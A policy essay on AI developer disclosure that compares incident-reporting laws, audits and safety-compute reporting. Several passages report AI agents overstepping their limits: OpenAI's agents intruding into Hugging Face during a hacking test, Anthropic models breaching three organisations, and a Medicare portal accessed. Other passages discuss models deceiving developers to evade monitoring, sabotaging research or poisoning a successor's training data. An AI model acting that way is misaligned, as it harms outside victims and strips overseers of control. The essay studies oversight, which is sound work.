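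Work units still don't measure how well crews did the work. Before 2008, a PG&E crew could have surveyed every gas line on its schedule and missed most of the leaks. The company would then have reported that it had finished the planned surveys and found few leaks, and both figures would have looked reassuring. An independent crew could have found missed leaks by resurveying a random sample of the same streets, even while the bonuses were in place.

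## Incident reports, safety frameworks and audits required of AI developers

AI laws in the United States and Europe require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in some places, undergo outside checks. There is no equivalent of PG&E's spending report for AI developers.

### The laws side by side

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and became the model for other states. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

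A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

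Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents, of which SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
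- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois' governor signed SB 315 that July. The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

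In Europe, the AI Act sets the basic duties, and a Code of Practice gives developers a way to meet them. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's relevant chapter. Companies that refuse, such as Meta, must show in other ways that they comply. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

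The table below covers only incident reports and outside checks. Its last row is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The three states and the bill also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Who checks |
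|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2027 | The same office reviews reports, and the attorney general can act on tips |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by that office | The office and the attorney general |
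| Illinois, SB 315 | Close to California's | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The developer's published safety documents | As in New York, plus private auditors from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | No incident reports | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators who test models |
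| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Like California's, but mostly without the need for an injury | 72 hours from reasonable belief | An Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2028, and redacted audit reports | Private auditors and, for the biggest developers, licensed verifiers |

All four American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists the deadlines and recipients for incident reports in Illinois.

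Europe requires the most follow-up. A developer must send an interim report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report that analyzes the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same information, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

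That list omits the date the developer discovered the incident. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, so the state cannot tell from the form alone whether a report is late. Adding the date would take a developer almost no effort.

### Where spending appears

SB 53 does not require developers to report what they spend on safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statements and audits among the Illinois duties, but not budgets, and RAISE follows the same template. The EU Code requires developers to give their risk-management staff appropriate resources and their evaluators enough computing power and engineering help, but this duty does not include publishing an amount.

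The FRONTIER Act uses a spending figure to decide which developers it covers. A large developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, who face stricter checks, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill counts spending whether the company books it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, so a company can't stay below the threshold by choosing one method over the other. Developers must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that spent $20 billion but had almost no revenue would fall outside both tiers.

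Developers' total spending would reveal little about safety even if they had to publish it. It combines training, security and evaluation, so a developer that doubled its testing budget could show the same increase as one that bought more chips. Only the licensed verifiers would have to report on their own finances, by disclosing where their funding comes from.

### Would the law have required a report?

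In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, claims that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which its controls failed to stop a model it used internally from hacking other companies. The institute does not name the incident, but the description fits this one. RAISE was not yet in force at the time.

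The intrusion caused no reported deaths or injuries, which rules out two of SB 53's four incident categories, those for model weights and loss of control. The category for catastrophic risk is closer, since its listed actions include a cyberattack without human oversight. But the law defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the harm was far smaller, so it is hard to argue that such a risk has materialized.

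That leaves deception, which requires no injury. The intrusion happened during a test of hacking ability, which isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exception for tests might not apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether its agents had deceived it or only got past weak controls, and whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that preferred not to report could defend answering no to either question. The Institute's claim is therefore a little too strong as a reading of the law, though it is probably right about what the law would have achieved.

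The claim is stronger if "disclose" means telling the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summary leaves out names and anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A developer that reported promptly would still not have had to publish anything about the incident.

The answer would probably be different under the FRONTIER Act, because its definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if no one is injured. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it kept control as long as it could shut the system down.

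The EU Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code therefore seems to cover an intrusion by a released model but may not cover the same intrusion by an unreleased one.

### When the clock starts

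According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July the company found that its agents had likely carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. A 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July would have expired on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that New York's 72 hours also run from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once one definitely has. A company that thinks its agents were probably responsible would therefore have to report in New York, but in California it could wait for its investigation to finish and argue that it had discovered nothing until then.

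The second case is OpenAI's access to a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. That delay would break a 72-hour rule, and would also break a 15-day rule unless OpenAI learned of the access on 26 August or later. Neither deadline necessarily applied, since accessing a website without injuring anyone would probably not be a critical safety incident under SB 53.

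On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests. The earliest event was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. These deadlines all start when the developer learns of an incident, so how much of that time would count against a developer depends on when it noticed. In California, a developer that takes three months to notice an intrusion and then reports it within ten days is on time, while one that notices the same day and reports after 16 days is late.

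The reporting deadline therefore gives developers no reason to look harder for incidents. Requiring the dates of the event, its discovery and the report would at least show how long discovery and reporting took. The average gap between event and discovery would measure how well a developer monitors its own systems.

Outsiders also learned of the Hugging Face intrusion more easily because the victim had its own logs and its own reasons to speak about it. If a model tampered with its developer's research, no outside victim would have a record of it, and the public would depend entirely on the developer to find and report it.

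### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Because the institute gave the total number of runs, readers can calculate that about 8 percent contained at least one unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate is probably between about 4 and 15 percent. The actions were also clustered, averaging nearly two per affected run. A hypothetical developer that reported 38 such actions in 20 of 1,220 runs would have twice as many actions to explain, but they would have occurred in fewer than 2 percent of its runs.

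The two rates would be comparable only if the tests were similar. A developer could lower its rate by adding easy runs, as with crashes per mile, unless it had to report separate rates for each type of task and level of model access.

None of the four items on California's incident form measures activity, so if the state's yearly summary records two incidents in 2027 and four in 2028, readers won't know whether models became less safe or developers used them more. The counts will most likely be close to zero because three of the four categories require an injury or a catastrophe, so a count of zero would be weak evidence of safety.

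Lawmakers could also require reports of dangerous abilities before they cause harm. The Institute for Progress describes another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, which would require a developer to report an internal model that shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Such events should be more common than injuries, but it is harder to say exactly when one has occurred.

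### AI incidents in securities filings

Listed companies already have to warn investors about material risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how far these warnings cover the harm AI systems do. The study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, beginning in 2016, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after the event.

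The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk and checked whether the types matched. In 49.7 percent of cases, the company had disclosed the relevant type by its next filing, usually before the incident. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites.

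Half is a generous estimate, because a match means only that the company had mentioned that type of risk. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7 percent. After another 23, they revised a warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

Coverage depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Filings covered the risk type in 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes involving driver assistance, but in only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Unlike the rule on mine citations, the rule governing these filings requires companies to disclose only what is material to investors, so one would expect them to omit harms that cost them nothing.

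The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Filings may have become more informative, or companies may have started to warn about everything. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research which found that companies' warnings predicted later breaches less well after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies then disclosed the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

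Two language models did most of the sorting, though one of them agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Securities filings would therefore have been little help to a reader interested in the developers that SB 53 mainly targets.

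### Models used inside the company

SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use but does not specify what they must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of information to include. The paper covers models that do sensitive work for the developer, such as writing the code that trains the next model, whether or not the public can also use them. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could, for example, poison its successor's training data.

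Their list covers the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards around them and the company's internal rules. From it they pick four priorities, which they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones in important areas, such as hacking
- which safeguards are in place
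- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

Only the last of the four items requires a number, and a developer could inflate it. Suppose engineers and models make 1,000 changes to the training process in a quarter and experts review 950 of them, or 95 percent. If the developer splits 100 trivial reviewed changes into ten pieces each, the share rises to 97 percent with no extra oversight. The 50 unreviewed changes could also be the most important ones. An outsider would learn more from picking a few dozen changes at random and asking for evidence of their review than from the percentage.

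Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders will struggle to verify such reports and that a developer could understate its risks. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that others can use against them later. Experience in other industries gives less reason for confidence, since factories in Gujarat also left a written record and much of it was false. Charnock and colleagues also note that a developer may avoid examining its own practices closely if it has to disclose what it finds.

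Outside testing can reveal problems that a written report would not. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since assessed risks from the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation.

### Developers that write their own standard

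A framework under SB 53 must address ten topics, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. The law does not specify how strict the thresholds must be. A developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Holding developers to their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises to repeat its safety tests every three months and another promises to repeat them "as appropriate". If both test twice a year, only the first has broken the law. A record of violations would then make the more ambitious developer look worse. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

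A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million. The penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. New York's penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The FRONTIER Act would treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so 30 days of delay could cost $30 million.

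California has no routine way to find violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who report dangers, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

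### Who picks the auditor

Illinois is the first American state to add a regular outside check on AI developers. From 2028, large developers must undergo an independent audit every year. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records that the developer hires the auditor. Latham & Watkins call these compliance audits, which suggests that the auditor will check whether a developer has followed its safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

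The FRONTIER Act describes a similar audit in more detail. A large developer would have to hire a third party each year to report whether it has substantially complied with its own framework, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would then have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

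These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest but not the main one, which is that the developer decides whether to hire the same auditor next year. An auditor who wants the work again has a reason to interpret "substantially complied" generously. Embarrassing findings may also be redacted, because they may well involve trade secrets, security or the developer's methods of preventing risk, which are all grounds for removing text.

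The bill limits developers' freedom to write their own standard. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Very large developers would also need a verifier, licensed by the department, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report first.

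Adequate means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could reach opposite answers because nobody has the data to settle how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model fails.

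Verifiers would propose their own tests and methods when they apply for a licence. Developers would choose among licensed verifiers, so they could look for the least demanding one. However, the department must find every part of a verifier's plan adequate, and it must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved prove inadequately safe. A verifier can protect itself if it has identified the weakness and recommended a suitable remedy, which gives it a reason to report problems. But the threat of losing a licence is weak if failures stay hidden, and the bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

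The EU Code instead has outside evaluators test the model itself. Kodama and Chen report that evaluators should have adequate access, staff and computing power, with at least 20 business days recommended before release. A developer does not need an outside evaluator for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", which gives it a reason to describe new models that way. These tests depend less on the developer's own promises than a compliance audit does, but they reveal little about whether its staff follow safe procedures every day.

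None of these schemes assigns auditors at random or requires a second team to repeat part of the work on a random sample of cases, two of the changes combined in the Gujarat experiment. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, as it would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. The department would have to choose to use this power, and a verifier who expected it to do so only after an accident would have less reason to be careful beforehand.

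## Safety budgets, staff and compute as disclosure items for AI developers

Neither California's law nor the European code requires AI developers to publish a safety budget. A law that did would have to define what counts as safety spending, and the choice of definition alone can change the reported figure tenfold.

### What the figure would count

A developer could report how much money it spends on safety, how many people work on it, what research they publish, or what share of the company's computing power (compute) they use. These measures can differ widely. For example, a team of 25 among 500 researchers is 5 percent of the research staff, but it may need only 1 percent of the compute if its members mostly study existing models.

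Definitions of safety differ even more. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 20 of them for work that somebody might call safety:

| Use | Units | Safety share if the definition includes this row and those above |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2 | 2% |
| Evaluations | 3 | 5% |
| Monitoring of deployed models | 5 | 10% |
| Training that makes models both safer and more useful | 10 | 20% |
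| Everything else | 80 | |

Alignment research aims to make models do what people intend, and few would dispute that it counts as safety work. Evaluations test for dangerous abilities, but a company may also run them to measure the quality of its product. The 10 units of mixed training are the hardest to classify. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do harm and is also easier to sell, so the developer would have done much of this training anyway. The developer can raise its reported safety share from 2 to 20 percent by reclassifying existing work, without moving any chips to different work.

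In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least one third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Whether a developer meets that target depends on what it counts as research, as well as what it counts as safety. Suppose the developer uses 40 of its 100 units to answer customers' requests and counts the other 60 as research. Under the broadest definition of safety, 20 of those 60 units go to safety, which is exactly one third and meets the target. A critic who counts only alignment research gets 2 out of 60, or about 3 percent.

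A budget may also miss some of the most expensive precautions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and lost ground to competitors as a result. No definition in the table counts the cost of a delay. Most of them count evaluations, so a developer that suspended them could report less safety compute for the months when it was most careful.

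### The case for requiring it anyway

The best argument for disclosing safety spending is that the alternatives work poorly for the worst risks. A developer could be heading for a catastrophe even though it has no incidents on record. Inspectors can't cite violations where no detailed rules exist, and auditors don't yet know which precautions work.

A spending figure also gives early warning, as a factory's maintenance budget does. A cut in safety research could lead to harm only years later, and the harm might never be traced to the cut, but readers of a quarterly figure would see the cut straight away.

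Developers may have no good measure of safety research results to report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, partly because AI systems may hide their misbehaviour. Showing that a new model is more trustworthy is much harder than showing that it writes better code, so outsiders may have to settle for knowing how much effort the developer puts into safety.

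Developers might want the figures too. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that it had to decide on its suspension without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If all developers reported the same items, a cautious company could see whether its rivals were also spending on safety, and might find it easier to defend its own spending to investors.

The figures would matter even more if governments tried to influence how developers divide their resources. The Institute for Progress proposes that the government plan for a point at which automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Developers would then have incentives to move compute and staff towards safety research, societal resilience or wider use of existing models. Without a breakdown of resources from before and after, officials could hardly tell whether a developer had done so. But the incentives would also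 reward developers for relabelling resources, as incentives did for Chinese firms that reported research spending.

The last argument is that developers already make public promises about their safety resources, and nobody outside can check them.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised this work a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members.

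*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though one said it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

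One source said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose the compute it had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units, so that the team was due 20 over four years. OpenAI could provide 5 units a year, or 1 a year for three years and 17 in the last. On the second schedule, it could have given the team very little compute until the summer of 2026 and still claimed to be keeping its promise. The 20 percent was also a share of the compute secured by July 2023, and the company kept growing after that. If OpenAI used 25 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 375 over the four years, and the promised 20 would be about 5 percent of the total.

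In July 2024, five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). OpenAI said that it would, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported, and Altman repeated the promise in a post that Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes. Yet the promise had changed:

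| | Amount | What the compute is for | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured to date | The Superalignment team's problem, controlling superintelligent AI | The next four years |
| Letter to senators, July 2024 | 20% of computing resources | Safety-related research | Multiple years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of computing resources | Safety efforts across the entire company | None given |

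The developer with 100 units uses 5 for alignment research and evaluations, so it would fall far short of a promise to devote at least 20 percent to safety research. But "safety efforts across the entire company" could include all 20 units, in which case it would meet the promise exactly. Windows Central also misreported the minimum as a maximum, telling its readers that OpenAI would allocate "up to" 20 percent.

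In April 2026, the New Yorker gave a more precise figure, reporting that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The hardware's age matters because a team's share of chips can overstate its share of compute. If a new chip does four times as much work per hour as an old one, a team with 8 percent of the chip-hours, all on old chips, gets only about 2 percent of the computing work.

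These accounts agree with each other and with what Leike wrote under his own name, so the team very probably got much less than it expected. They don't show whether OpenAI broke the promise as written, which still had three years to run when the team closed, or how much compute other safety work received. A quarterly table of compute by team would have answered both questions. Instead, the public relied on people who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares.

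### What outsiders can estimate

Without such a table, researchers have tried to work out developers' safety effort from what is public. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI companies, has broken down the expenses of three developers:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
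| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are more reliable than those for Anthropic, because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates somewhat speculative.

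None of the columns lists safety spending separately. Anthropic's research compute figure would be $4.1 billion whether the company had spent $40 million or $1 billion of it on alignment. More complete accounts wouldn't solve this, since the two companies with full accounts didn't report safety spending separately either.

Publications are easier to sort by subject. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, then used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The estimated safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

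That surprising result may come from the sample. A reader pointed out that Finke had not included Anthropic's separate alignment site, where it publishes many safety posts. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share regardless of how it treats its main models. Finke also acknowledges that blog posts represent very different amounts of work.

A deeper problem is that companies choose what to publish. Other commenters noted that the leading laboratories rarely share research that would improve a competitor's best models. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 40 capability projects, and publishes all the safety projects but only 5 of the capability projects. Safety is 20 percent of its research but 67 percent of its publications. If the company also withheld those 5 capability papers, safety's share of its publications would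 rise to 100 percent.

Headcounts have similar problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate to suggest that everyone who focuses on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. An estimate this rough can't show whether a particular company is adding or losing safety staff. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on artificial general intelligence safety had left. This figure is more useful because it tracks one group over time, but a count by team can still mislead when a company reorganises. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, the team's headcount was zero, even if former members kept working on safety elsewhere.

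### Researchers who are not on the payroll

Headcount is also becoming less informative because AI agents now do part of the research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task after a general request and a person supervises and approves the result.

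Suppose a developer has 200 researchers, 20 of whom work on safety, and gives each safety researcher 5 agents and everyone else 50. Safety still has 10 percent of the staff, but only 100 of the 9,100 agents, or about 1 percent. The developer could greatly reduce safety's share of its effort this way without dismissing or reassigning anyone.

Changes in the total are also hard to interpret. A falling headcount may mean that AI agents have replaced people, or that the company is short of money. Chan and colleagues expect that staff numbers could stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while some essential tasks still depend on them.

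Another reason to count staff is that somebody has to check the agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. If a company's agents produce ten times as much code and its staff stays the same size, each person has ten times as much to review. Headcount therefore indicates how much human oversight is possible, though not how much takes place.

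Compute figures account for automated work better than staff lists do, because agents run on chips. In the example above, if all agents use the same amount of compute, the 100 safety agents would use about 1 percent of the total for agents. Readers would see this imbalance in a breakdown of compute by purpose, but not in the staff list.

### Fourteen metrics and a preference for confidentiality

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Four of them come close to the resource and incident figures that a legislator might consider:

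| Metric | How feasible it is | How sensitive it is | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring depends on funding and the labour market |
| Distribution of compute across activities | Moderate to high | High | Companies may sort the same activity differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending ("capital share") | High | Moderate | It also moves with chip prices and the size of training runs |
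| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Systems may evade detection |

These metrics were not designed to measure safety effort, and most of them would measure it poorly. Suppose a developer spends 60 on compute, 30 on staff and 10 on other research costs, so its capital share is 60 percent. If it dismisses safety researchers who cost 5, the share rises to 63 percent, as it would if the developer dismissed any other staff who cost the same. The compute metric separates activities such as training, evaluation and internal use of models, but it has no category for safety research. Headcount is the exception, because it is meant to be broken down by team.

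The subversion metric counts incidents rather than resources. It covers events such as an AI system sabotaging an experiment or hiding its misbehaviour. For each one, developers would record how they noticed it, how severe it was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Unlike most critical safety incidents in California's law, these attempts would count even if they failed and hurt nobody.

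Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, with the data perhaps published only as industry-wide totals. They name compute distribution, capital share, subversion incidents and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as promising candidates for this reporting. They leave measuring headcount to companies and outside researchers, who can partly estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn.

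Developers would be more willing to be frank about compute if their figures were confidential, because those figures reveal a lot to competitors. But an industry-wide figure can't show whether any one company kept a promise. If three developers of equal size give safety 1, 4 and 25 percent of their compute, the published average of 10 percent conceals how little the first one gives. An official who receives the separate figures could still act on them if the government has staff who understand them and a law that lets them respond.

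Bodkin and colleagues object that the metrics come with no threshold at which a developer should stop or slow down. This is a fair criticism of the metrics as a safety mechanism, but it matters less for disclosure, because readers can learn from a figure even if it doesn't require the developer to act. A threshold would also give developers a stronger reason to distort the figure.

### What to leave voluntary

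The Institute for Progress also asks developers to publish how they divide compute among the main kinds of training, other research and serving customers, along with changes in research staff and in the use of AI for research. It does not recommend requiring these disclosures by law. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

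This division fits a little awkwardly with the institute's own argument. The institute says the public interest in companies' automation of research is extraordinary enough to outweigh concerns about commercial secrets, and it generally prefers publication to confidential reports. If so, it is unclear why disclosure should depend on a company's goodwill. A voluntary system would also be least reliable when readers most need the information, because a developer that has cut its safety compute can stop publishing the breakdown. The best defence of the division is that a bad mandate could do harm. There are no agreed categories yet, and a law that fixed them too early could lead developers to direct effort towards whatever the categories happened to include.

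The institute describes three federal bills that bear on AI systems used inside companies, but it doesn't mention safety budgets in its account of any of them. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act deal with risk assessments and incidents. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of the law or dangers to the public. It might not have covered a complaint that OpenAI broke its voluntary 20 percent compute promise, since that is not obviously any of these.

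OpenAI's latest proposal would instead require companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability, according to InfoCom. Those levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures with its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. They couldn't verify a developer's account of its compute either, unless someone outside the company could see the records.

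### Making the figure harder to bend

Compute logs are a better starting point for disclosure than spending figures. Chan and colleagues note that developers already track compute closely to manage their costs. Overpaying a sister company for chips would also raise reported spending without adding computing work. A rule could count operations performed instead of hours, so that work on old and new hardware can be compared.

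The logs show that a job ran, but someone still has to decide what it was for. Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each job automatically. This would take the decision away from the team that wants credit, but labeling errors can badly distort the total for a small category. Suppose alignment research uses 2 of every 100 units of compute. If the software labels those 2 units correctly but also labels 3 percent of the other 98 as alignment research, it will report about 4.9 units, more than double the true amount.

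A developer can also raise its reported share by running real jobs that achieve nothing. If it repeats old evaluations on 10 units of idle compute, its evaluation share rises from 3 out of 100 units to 13 out of 110, or 12 percent. If researchers instead find a way to run the same test with half the compute, the developer reports a lower share but is just as safe.

Fixed categories would help with the argument over definitions, because the developer would publish 2, 3, 5 and 10 on separate lines and readers could decide which to add up. Mixed training needs its own line so that it can't inflate the others unnoticed. Suppose that next year alignment research rises from 2 units to 6 while mixed training falls from 10 to 6. The developer may have changed its priorities, or it may have renamed 4 units of ordinary training. The total would still be 20, but readers could see the shift in the separate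 lines and ask about it. Comparisons between companies would remain unreliable because their research is organised differently, so the lines would be most useful for following one company over time.

An outside auditor could check whether the jobs that a developer labels as safety belong in that category. If a tenth of them don't, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled job. Judging what counts as safety is harder, since two competent auditors could disagree about training that makes a model more obedient.

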